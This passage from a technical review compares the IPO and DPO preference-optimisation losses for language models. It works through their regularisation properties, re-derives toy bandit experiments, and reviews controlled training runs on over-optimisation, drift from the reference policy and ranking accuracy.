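|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
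| 5 | 0.038 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0 | −3.60 |

DPO always pushes the gap h wider, though the push weakens as h grows. SLiC stops pushing once h passes 10, and IPO pushes h back down once it passes the target of 5. All pairs share the same network weights, so training on one pair can widen the gap of another. If that carries a pair's gap past 10, IPO reduces it, SLiC leaves it there and DPO widens it slightly further.

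Tang and colleagues conclude that, at a fixed β, a loss regularises more strongly if it stops pushing the margin up, or pushes it back down, once the margin is large enough. They add that DPO should also behave reasonably in practice, since preferences are almost never unanimous. That is true of raters, but a dataset with one label per pair contains no disagreement about any pair.

### A penalty on the data and a penalty on the policy

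IPO's squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero when the policy equals the reference. Away from that point they can differ widely. Let u(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). When both responses in a pair come independently from the sampling distribution μ,

E[ ½h² ] = variance of u(y), with y drawn from μ

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of u(y), with y drawn from π

Although the ½h² penalty is a variance and the KL divergence is an average, Tang and colleagues show that gradient steps on the two would point in the same direction if the pairs came from the current policy instead of μ. (They state that the two gradients are equal, but working through the terms gives a factor of two, which the regularisation strength can absorb.) The important difference is therefore that RLHF computes the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, while IPO computes it on responses collected before training.

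Tang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example in which the policy generates numbers instead of text. Their reference policy mixes three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with standard deviations of 0.1 and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The sampling distribution mixes three narrower curves in equal parts, with centres drawn at random between −1 and 1. The policy being trained is the reference distribution shifted by c, its only adjustable parameter. At c = 0 both penalties are zero. But between c = −1 and c = 1 the penalty on the data has several minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent can settle in one of these while the KL divergence stays high.

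For example, suppose two of the sampling distribution's curves are centred at 0 and the third at 0.8. When c = 0.8, the policy's curves are centred at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Around 0 and 0.8, where all the data are, the policy's density is close to the reference's, so the penalty on the data is only about 0.07. But 30% of the policy's outputs fall around 1.6, where the reference policy produces almost nothing, and the KL divergence is about 9.6. At c = 0.6, the penalty is about 1.07 and the KL divergence is about 6.8. Raising c from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore cuts the penalty by over 90% but increases the KL divergence by about 40%.

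Tang and colleagues point out that the two penalties agree well near the reference policy, where training always starts. In their language-model runs, the penalties also agreed more closely under strong regularisation than under weak regularisation.

The same mismatch affects the whole objective. Let π_opt be the best policy under J_IPO, and let v(y) = log( π(y)/π_opt(y) ). IPO's loss exceeds its minimum by twice the variance of v over the data. The policy's J_IPO falls short of the maximum by τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt), which is τ times the average of v over the policy's own responses. Both gaps are zero at π_opt, but if the policy cannot reach π_opt, one may be small while the other is large.

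Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO and RLHF can have different best policies when early stopping, weight decay or limited network capacity restricts the policies that training can reach. They suggest that IPO may have a similar problem.

How much the loss guarantees depends on how well the data cover the responses that matter. Suppose that neither π nor π_opt gives any response more than C times the probability that μ gives it, and let ΔL be the excess of the loss over its minimum. Then

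shortfall in J_IPO ≤ τ · √(2C · ΔL)

This follows because the average of v over π_opt's responses is −KL(π_opt ‖ π), which is never positive, so the shortfall is at most τ times the difference between v's averages under π and π_opt. Each of these averages differs from the average under μ by at most √(C · variance of v), and the variance is ΔL/2.

C can be very large for long texts. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that μ does, the whole response is about 14,000 times as likely under the policy as under μ. The bound is then more than 100 times looser than with perfect coverage.

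### Ratios and absolute probabilities

IPO's loss depends on the probabilities of two responses only through their ratio. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number M leaves DPO's loss unchanged, because log M cancels in h. The same is true of IPO. They argue that IPO limits how far the ratio moves from the reference policy's ratio, but not how far each probability moves from its reference value.

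Suppose the reference policy answers the leap-year question with A 1% of the time, B 3% of the time, and other texts the rest of the time. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so the odds of A against B should rise from 1/3 to about 49. The loss is zero for a policy that writes A 3.92% of the time and B 0.08% of the time, and also for one that writes A 0.01% of the time and B 0.0002% of the time. The second policy writes the preferred answer a hundred times less often than the reference policy does, and writes other texts 99.99% of the time.

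In Azar and colleagues' example with a uniform reference policy and no data on y₃, the IPO loss fixes only the odds of y₁ against y₂, at e. All policies with those odds have the same loss, but their KL divergence from the reference ranges from 0.07, when y₃ has a probability of 36%, to nearly 1.10, the largest value possible with three responses, when y₃ has almost all the probability.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a general version of the argument using linear algebra. Their matrix Q has one row for each comparison and one column for every possible prompt-response pair. Each row has +1 in the winner's column, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying Q by the vector of log π − log π_ref values gives the gaps, and DPO, SLiC and IPO depend on the policy only through those gaps.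 Any change to log π that Q maps to zero (a change in the *null space* of Q) therefore does not change the loss. The null space is huge because there are far more possible responses than comparisons.

Not every such change yields a valid policy, because the probabilities for each prompt must still add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues show that there are infinitely many valid minima under two conditions:

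1. Some change affects only responses in the data and leaves every gap unchanged.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the data.

One can then lower the probabilities of responses in the data and move the freed probability to unseen responses. Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁. DPO's loss is lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, so a policy that splits its output evenly between them has no lower a loss than one that always writes y₃. IPO's loss on the two labels adds up to 2h² + 1/(2τ²), which is lowest at h = 0, so with a uniform reference policy it has the same minima as DPO's loss.

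Lowering the log-probabilities of all of a prompt's responses in the data by the same amount never changes a gap, so the first condition can be met without contradictory labels. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition harder to satisfy and use the contradictory labels to meet it. Those labels matter for DPO because its loss has no finite minimum on a unanimous pair. IPO's minimum is finite with or without them, so the argument applies to IPO even when no labels conflict.

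Training doesn't necessarily reach the bad minima. In Azar and colleagues' example, suppose each response has its own adjustable logit and training starts from the uniform policy. Gradient descent on the IPO loss then raises the logit of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. The final probabilities are about 51%, 19% and 31%, with a KL divergence of 0.08, close to the smallest that the target allows. There is no such guarantee for a language model, because its responses share weights and an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of texts outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to unseen sequences in a small artificial environment.

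Preferred responses often become less likely during training, but this alone does not prove a fault. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference policy, log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once π differs from π_ref. We should therefore expect some decline whenever the policy changes. We cannot tell from the average whether the lost probability has gone to better answers or to nonsense.

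To remedy this, Jiang and colleagues add a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The term constrains absolute probabilities as well as ratios, because probabilities add up to one and keeping those examples likely leaves less probability for everything else. It also removes the need to hold a reference model in memory, but the developer must have the fine-tuning data and choose another weight.

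The added term also gives weaker protection against strange outputs than RLHF's penalty. In effect it penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large when the policy stops writing what the reference policy writes. Suppose a policy copies the reference 90% of the time and otherwise writes one particular text that the reference gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is then only 0.11, while the divergence that RLHF penalises, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is 4.3.

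### Improving some prompts without spoiling others

Even with perfect coverage, IPO applies the same pressure whether or not the reference policy needs to change. Hu and colleagues raised this objection in *New Desiderata* and developed it the following year in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Their ideal policy produces responses in proportion to raters' preferences, so if 75% of raters prefer A to B, it should produce A three times as often as B. They argue that a good training method should leave the reference policy alone on prompts where it already does this and improve it on the others, which they call *preservation*.

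In the original leap-year example, raising A from 25% to the raters' 75% multiplies its odds by nine, from 1/3 to 3. IPO does this at a τ of about 0.11. On a second prompt, 75% of raters might again prefer one answer, but the reference policy already writes it 75% of the time. At the same τ, IPO also multiplies these odds by nine, so the policy writes the preferred answer 96% of the time. DPO produces the same two results at τ = 0.5.

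The theorem in *Explicit Preference Optimization* covers DPO, IPO and a wide range of related losses. It assumes that each prompt has one pair of responses, that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and are never unanimous, and that at least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability. Finding the best gap is the same mathematical problem for those two prompts, so both get the same gap. Improving the bad prompt requires a nonzero gap, which then applies to the good prompt too.

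Whether this is a defect depends on what the policy is for. A developer who wants the answers that most raters prefer may be happy with 96%. RLHF also fails the test, because its closed form multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends on the rewards and τ, not on how good the reference policy already is. The objection therefore applies to penalising distance from a reference policy in this way, and is not a reason to choose DPO over IPO.

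A similar argument explains why neither IPO nor DPO can in general meet what Hu and colleagues call the *interpolation* criterion, which requires the policy to match the raters' split as regularisation weakens. If the gap is finite, the policy's odds are still a multiple of the reference policy's odds, and if it is infinite, one response's probability goes to zero.

The 2025 paper proposes two replacement losses under the name EXPO (explicit preference optimization). The first, which the 2024 paper had introduced as TYPO, is

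E[ log( 1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w) ) ] − λ · E[ log π(y) ], with y in the second term drawn from π_ref

The first term is DPO's loss with τ = 1 and no reference policy, and it is minimised by a policy that matches the raters' split. The second term, like Jiang and colleagues' addition, favours whatever the reference policy generates. If the reference policy is already ideal, it minimises both terms, so the loss doesn't pull the trained policy away from it. This version needs responses sampled from the reference policy, but none from the policy being trained.

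The second loss needs only the preference pairs. Let q be the policy's share for the preferred response, π(y_w)/( π(y_w) + π(y_l) ), and let q_ref be the same share under the reference policy. The loss is

E[ ( q − λ · q_ref − (1 − λ) )² ], with λ between 0 and 1

As with IPO, averaging over repeated labels makes the result depend on how strongly raters prefer a response. The best share for a response is λ times its share under the reference policy plus 1 − λ times the proportion of raters who prefer it. If the reference share and the proportion of raters are both 75%, the best share is 75% for every λ. On the leap-year prompt, λ = 0.2 gives 0.2 · 25% + 0.8 · 75% = 65%.

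Both losses define the ideal policy through the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that IPO avoids. Their guarantees also require labels whose average matches the raters' true split, and a single label per pair cannot provide that. If the single label favours the better answer on the good prompt, the second loss at λ = 0.2 raises that answer's share from 75% to 95%, and the first loss at λ = 0.05 raises it to 99%. Hu and colleagues used these values of λ on a public dataset of dialogues with single labels. Like IPO, the second loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each pair, so it leaves the probability of unseen responses just as free.

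## Small constructed examples

Azar and colleagues ran their experiments on problems with no prompt and at most four possible responses, and trained no language models. They called the results "sufficient to prove" that IPO suits sampled preferences better than DPO does. In problems this small, each response can have its own logit, and a few lines of algebra give the policy that minimises each loss. The algebra confirms their first experiment with sampled preferences, but the data they describe for the other two do not lead to the results they report.

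### A clear ranking

In the first experiment, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, with one label per pair. The policy is a softmax over three logits. Azar and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO's policy always ended up choosing a, whatever the value of τ, while IPO's policy stayed spread out when τ was large.

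Both results follow from the losses. DPO's loss on every pair keeps falling as the gaps grow, and the three labels never conflict, so nothing stops the growth. For IPO, let h₁ be the gap between a and b and h₂ the gap between b and c. The gap between a and c is then h₁ + h₂, and the loss is proportional to

( h₁ − 1/(2τ) )² + ( h₂ − 1/(2τ) )² + ( h₁ + h₂ − 1/(2τ) )²

Setting both slopes to zero gives 2h₁ + h₂ = 1/τ and h₁ + 2h₂ = 1/τ, so h₁ = h₂ = 1/(3τ). With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities are:

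| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

At τ = 0.1, IPO's policy is nearly as greedy as DPO's. The methods differ clearly only under stronger regularisation.

The ten seeds gave almost identical curves, so the outcome doesn't depend on randomness in the optimisation, but it does require long training. Each step used nine labels drawn at random from the three, so the policy was trained on each label about 54,000 times. Rafailov and colleagues trained their language models on each pair once. The experiment shows where DPO ends up if training continues long enough, but not how close an ordinary run comes to that result.

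Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other losses. SLiC's hinge loss and a truncated squared loss, which is flat beyond the target, also kept the policy from becoming deterministic. The hinge loss is zero for every policy whose successive gaps are at least 1/τ, including policies that almost always choose a. Training avoids those policies because gradient descent from the uniform policy stops at the first zero-loss policy it reaches, which at τ = 1 chooses a, b and c 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. IPO's loss, by contrast, has a single minimum here, so the trained policy doesn't depend on the starting point.

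Hu and colleagues replaced the unanimous labels with preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model: 67% of raters prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 86% prefer a to c. A policy that matches these preferences chooses a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. They trained with τ = 0.00001 (λ in their notation), and both DPO and IPO collapsed onto a. Their own method, EXPO, came close to the 60/30/10 split.

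The collapse comes from setting τ almost to zero. If the reference policy is uniform, DPO's best policy at τ = 1 is exactly 60/30/10, and IPO's at τ = 0.21 is the same to within about 0.1 percentage points. Tuning τ is enough in this example, but it wasn't in the second test, which had two prompts. The reference policy already matched the raters on the first prompt and was wrong on the second. As τ fell, DPO and IPO moved away from the raters' preferences on the first prompt, and they improved on the second only once τ was low enough. EXPO improved on the second prompt and stayed accurate on the first across a wide range of settings.

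### The unobserved pair

The next experiment concerns responses that never win a comparison. Azar and colleagues expect these to be common in real data, because many responses in a small dataset will appear only once. They argue that the policy should stay close to the reference on such responses for safety, since the data contain so little information about them. They report that the reference policy had no effect on DPO's result at any τ, while IPO changed the probability of the response that never won gradually as τ changed.

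The printed dataset cannot produce these curves. Its two labels, a beats b and b beats a, are the contradictory pair that Rafailov and colleagues analysed. Both losses are lowest at h = 0 for this pair, and a uniform policy already has h = 0, so both methods start at their minimum. Response c appears in neither label, so its logit receives no gradient. All three probabilities should therefore stay at one third under both methods, apart from small fluctuations from random sampling.

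Azar and colleagues' preprint of 2023 contains the same two labels, so the error, if it is one, did not arise in the conference version. They did not release their code. The surrounding text mentions two observed preferences, no data on the pair a and c, and a response that never wins. The labels "a beats b" and "c beats b" would fit all of this. With those labels, DPO drives b to zero and splits the rest between a and c. IPO gives b a probability of

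1 / ( 1 + 2e^(1/(2τ)) )

which is 32% at τ = 10, 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1. This matches the reported behaviour, but it is only a guess at what they ran.

The general claim about DPO doesn't depend on this experiment, because it follows from the loss. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) later adapted these tests for two objectives and kept the contradictory labels for one of them, under the name "unobserved preferences".

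### Four responses and a cycle

The conference version adds a harder case. Each entry below is the share of raters who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁. Response y₄ beats all three. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y₄ and DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for y₁ over y₂, which "heavily skews" the result. They also report that DPO does not stay near the uniform reference policy as τ grows.

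IPO's result is easy to confirm, because its best policy depends only on the average of each row. DPO's optimum generally has no closed form, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a first-order condition determines it and a computer or a patient person can solve it. If all pairs are equally common, the results are:

| Response | Average win rate | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 |
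|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.4975 | 25% | 21% | 12% | 0.02% |
| y₂ | 0.3775 | 22% | 13% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| y₃ | 0.4375 | 23% | 16% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| y₄ | 0.6875 | 30% | 50% | 78% | 99.98% |

DPO ranks responses by average win rate when the reference policy is uniform, so an exact DPO fit also ranks y₄ first. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't support the explanation either, because the 99% entry raises y₁'s average only to 0.60, while y₄'s is 0.82.

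Uneven sampling could account for the reported choice. If raters compared y₁ with y₂ more than about 22 times as often as any other pair, DPO would rank y₁ first. IPO would still rank y₄ first, however often raters compared y₁ with y₂. This supports the idea that extreme preferences influence DPO more than IPO, but only when sampling is very uneven.

Another possible cause is a small sample of labels, which would also explain why τ had so little effect. No entry in the matrix is 0 or 1, so the exact DPO policy approaches the uniform policy as τ grows, choosing y₄ only 27% of the time at τ = 10. With few labels, all the labels for some pairs would agree by chance, and the reference policy could then have no effect on the DPO policy. It would still take some luck for y₁ to come out on top, since with one label per pair it has a 6% chance of winning all three of its comparisons. Azar and colleagues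 don't state how many labels they drew or how often they sampled each pair, so the cause remains unknown.

### One preference in a tree

In the experiments so far, each response had its own logit. Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem that is closer to text, because all responses share the same weights, as they do in a language model. The policy is a small recurrent neural network that picks three actions in a row, as a language model picks tokens. Each action is chosen from three options and leads to a new branch of a tree, so there are 27 possible sequences.

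They first fine-tuned the network on three example sequences. Then they trained it on a single preference between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Their β equals τ for DPO and SLiC but 2τ for IPO, so IPO's target gaps were 100, 10 and 2.

All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that appeared in neither the examples nor the preference pair, and most of that share went to a few of these sequences. In the IPO and SLiC runs, even the preferred sequence could lose much of its probability. The pattern was similar at every β.

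With shared weights, IPO's finite target didn't keep the rest of the distribution in place. Separate logits would have given a very different result. Suppose fine-tuning left each example sequence with a probability of about one third. Gradient descent on IPO's loss at β = 0.1 would then raise the preferred sequence's logit by 5 and lower the dispreferred sequence's by 5, giving the preferred sequence about 99% of the probability.

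The experiment is not enough to rank the three losses. The results were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repeats of that run also varied. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately used a single preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of data that language models face. They did not train an RLHF policy in the tree for comparison.

### A policy with one parameter

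Shared parameters can cause problems even when the data cover every response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0, up to a constant. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the number of labels is unlimited. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its logits are θ, −θ and 0, so it can make y₁ more likely only by making y₂, the best response, less likely.

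Suppose most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. Raters usually prefer y₁, so the best fit to those comparisons has a positive θ. The trained policy then favours y₁ over y₂, and its average score falls below that of the uniform policy it started from. Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where the average reward can't fall.

The example was built to show a failure of DPO, but IPO fails in exactly the same cases. Both losses are convex in θ and slope in the same direction at θ = 0, so the values of θ that minimize them always have the same sign. That sign is wrong whenever the comparison of y₁ with y₃ is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other comparisons.

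When that comparison is ten times as common as the others and τ = 1, the average score drops from 1 to 0.90 under DPO and to 0.97 under IPO. When all the comparisons are equally common, it rises to 1.17 under DPO and to 1.04 under IPO. Both changes are smaller under IPO because it moves the policy less at the same τ.

Another group of bandit experiments compares DPO and IPO with a method that keeps gathering feedback as it learns. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), the DPO and IPO policies used one logit per response, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, and were trained for 20,000 steps. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, concludes from this comparison that online learning is necessary for the best results when the reference policy is far from optimal. The 2024 paper acknowledges that judging DPO and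 IPO on offline data alone is unfair. Its comparison measures the value of new feedback more than the difference between the two losses.

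## Controlled training runs on fixed data

In the small examples, training continued until each policy was close to its optimum. Language-model training usually stops much earlier, often after a single pass through the data, when IPO's finite target may not yet matter. In 2024, two groups tested this by training the same models on the same preference pairs while varying the loss and the regularisation strength. Tang and colleagues found that all the losses did about equally well once each had a suitable τ. In their study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO drifted and deteriorated less than DPO. Part of the difference comes from the notation, because the same β regularises IPO more strongly than DPO.

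### Quality against drift

Measuring over-optimisation takes a great many judgements, because one has to score many policies at many points in training. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and treated its preferences as the truth. This "golden" model relabelled the whole dataset, and much smaller T5 models then trained on the new labels. (The paper gives their size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.)

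For each of six losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, the researchers swept β and used two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a test every 2,000. In each test, the policy wrote summaries for 256 prompts, and the golden model compared them with summaries from a fixed opponent, a policy trained directly against the golden model.

Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The curves of win rate against KL divergence nearly coincided, peaking at similar heights and divergences. On this evidence, a developer can reach the same quality with any of the losses by choosing τ and the stopping point well.

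The best β differed between losses. The squared loss (IPO) and the truncated squared loss peaked near β = 1, and most of the others near 10. Converted to τ, that is about 0.5 for IPO and 10 for DPO, a factor of 20, whereas the expansion around the reference policy predicts a factor of four. The measurement is too coarse to contradict the prediction, because the values of β that Tang and colleagues discuss are at least tenfold apart, and when they present the same DPO runs another way, they put the best overall performance at β of about 1.

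A second experiment used the original human labels, with Google's PaLM 2 judging each policy against the supervised model. On 2,000 test summaries, nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the peak results were again similar. At β = 0.1, policies trained with different losses performed about equally when compared directly.

Tang and colleagues also recorded how well IPO's penalty on the data tracked the KL divergence. In the range where the two agreed best, the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Both grew about a hundredfold, so their description of the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic is true only in absolute terms.

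The tenfold difference in level is more informative. If the pairs had come from the reference policy and the trained policy had moved only slightly from it, the divergence would be about half the penalty. Even at the low end of the range, where this approximation should be reasonable, the divergence was about 20 times that. The policies had moved much further from the reference policy on their own summaries than one would expect from the penalty on the dataset's summaries.

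### Decline within a single pass

Rafailov and colleagues trained larger models for a shorter time. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out prompts.

Each run made one pass through the data, or about 720 steps at 128 pairs per step. If Tang and colleagues used the batch size of 32 that they report for their other runs, their 20,000 steps would be about seven passes through a dataset of this size.

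Over-optimisation appeared within a single pass over the data. Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the weakly regularised runs did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept rising. That peak came after only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

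The researchers fitted these curves with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF in 2023. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it is

R(d) = d · ( a − b log d )

where R is the gain in quality and a and b are constants to fit. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If d is k times its value at the peak, the remaining share of the peak gain is k(1 − log k). At four times the peak's KL divergence (k = 2), 61% of the gain is left, and at 7.4 times (k = e) nothing is left.

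This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support R rising and then falling as d increases, but not the logarithmic form in particular. Gao and colleagues used the score of a separate reward model as R, while Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates.

Part of the decline may come from policies exploiting simple features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). Length was a better predictor for small models and for those kept close to the reference. At 2.8 billion parameters, a length penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL, but did not remove the hump and may have made over-optimisation worse.

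IPO's one advantage over the other two losses was that it ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. At 1 billion parameters, models trained with any of the three losses deteriorated almost immediately. At 6.9 billion, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation, but a shallow decline would be hard to see because a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of dialogues, but reported only DPO and SLiC.

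### Correcting for scale

Both papers write the losses as functions of βh, with IPO's as (βh − 1)², so IPO's τ equals β/2. Near the reference policy, DPO at a given τ behaves like IPO at τ/4. IPO at a given β is therefore regularised about twice as strongly as DPO at the same β, and corresponds to DPO at 2β. If Rafailov and colleagues' code instead used the original form of the loss, with a target of 1/(2β) for h, the factor would be four.

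Some of IPO's lower divergence therefore comes from a difference in units. The same difference could explain its milder over-optimisation, since a run that doesn't pass the peak of the curve can't show the decline after it. Showing that the squared loss itself is better would require IPO to have a higher win rate than DPO at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues' curves for this comparison show no clear difference.

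However, scale is probably only part of the explanation. IPO at β matches DPO at 2β only near the reference. At h = 1/β, where IPO stops widening the gap, the gradient of DPO at 2β is still 24% of its initial size. Tang and colleagues' results for the exponential loss e^(−βh) also suggest that the loss's shape matters. Near the reference, this loss has the same balance of preference and penalty as IPO's squared loss, so if scale were the whole explanation, the two should produce equal drift at the same β. Under strong regularisation, the exponential loss produced about as much drift as DPO, and the squared loss produced less. The exponential loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the gap widens.

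A fair comparison would plot quality against KL divergence for each loss over a wide range of τ, and would tune the learning rate and stopping point separately for each loss, because these control how far the policy moves. Comparing single runs at the same β shows only which loss makes the policy drift less when β is not tuned.

### Later runs with separate tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this standard. It compared eight losses on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, with at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, several learning rates. This took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why few comparisons are so thorough.

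After tuning, IPO and DPO performed almost equally well. On 500 Reddit examples, GPT-4o chose IPO's summary over the reference 91.4% of the time and DPO's 91.2%. On six sets of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, IPO averaged 30.0% and DPO 30.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, IPO averaged 32.3% and DPO 32.8%. The standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.3 points in each case.

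The best settings were far apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the original IPO loss, so their β is τ for both methods.

| Model and training data | Best τ for DPO | Best τ for IPO | DPO ÷ IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |
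| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of prompts and responses with preferences labelled by GPT-4. IPO needed the smaller τ in all six cases. The geometric mean of the ratios is 5.6, which is reasonably close to the predicted ratio of four given how widely spaced the tested values were. Using the same τ for both methods would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

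These values also suggest that IPO's finite target matters little in well-tuned runs. At τ = 0.001 the target gap is 500, which means multiplying the odds of the preferred response by e^500. One pass at a learning rate of a millionth or less probably leaves the gap well below 500. Below the target, IPO widens the gap just as DPO does, and the learning rate and length of training provide much of the regularisation.

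Whether a loss was *pairwise* or *pointwise* mattered more. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between two responses. Pointwise losses separately raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the other. On Mistral 7B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on every measure. The two groups were much closer on the 3-billion-parameter model.

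Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting the scores of all the responses to a prompt together, which does not change their ranking. They tested this on networks with one to eight hidden units. When they added a constant to both scores on some prompts, pairwise losses ranked more accurately at intermediate sizes, but the difference disappeared at larger sizes. Without the added constant, all the losses were equally accurate. IPO's loss does not depend on absolute probabilities, which leaves unseen responses unconstrained but may also make learning easier.

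In these experiments, DPO and IPO did better than the other pairwise losses when the starting model had seen only 1–5% of the supervised data, possibly because both use a reference policy.

### Ranking the pairs correctly

A policy can lower its loss on a pair and still not favour the preferred response. The log-ratio gap h measures the change from the reference policy, so a positive h may only mean that the policy favours the wrong response less than the reference policy does. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other.

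For IPO, they prove a simple condition for when the trained policy ranks a pair correctly. Let s = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ), which is negative if the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly. At zero loss, the trained policy's log-odds for the preferred response are s + 1/(2τ), so the ranking is still wrong if s is below −1/(2τ). Otherwise, the ranking is correct once the loss falls to (s + 1/(2τ))² or less.

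In the leap-year example, s is −1.1, and we assume the dataset has one vote, for A. At τ = 1 the target gap is 0.5, and a policy with zero loss writes A 35% of the time. A zero-loss policy ranks A first only if τ is below 0.45. At τ = 0.1 the loss starts at 25, and the ranking flips when the loss falls to 15.2. DPO's loss at the same τ starts at 0.693, and the ranking flips at 0.640.

Reference policies can be much further off on long responses. If s is −50, IPO can't correct the ranking by fitting that pair unless τ is below 0.01. DPO has no such cutoff, but at τ = 0.1 its loss on that pair would have to fall to 0.007, which few runs would reach. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest giving IPO a separate target for each pair that depends on s.

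Their measurements cover models trained with DPO and RLHF, not IPO. On one dataset with several human votes per pair, four well-known chat models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. Length matters because longer texts have lower probabilities and preferred responses tend to be longer. Without the adjustment, perfect optimisation at a middling τ would have given 93–99%. When a Pythia model trained with DPO reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked. IPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's on any pair below IPO's target, so a short IPO run could easily leave most misranked pairs uncorrected too.

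Higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better text. In the DPO runs, accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues included IPO and used a looser test, whether h is positive. Larger IPO models passed this test more often and also wrote better summaries, but among models of the same size, passing it more often was not associated with a higher win rate.

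### When preferred responses lose probability

The gap can also widen while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Some decline is normal in a policy that started from fine-tuning on preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues measured this decline on held-out pairs and compared it with the win rate. As preferred responses became less likely, summaries first improved and then got worse, much as they did when KL divergence rose.

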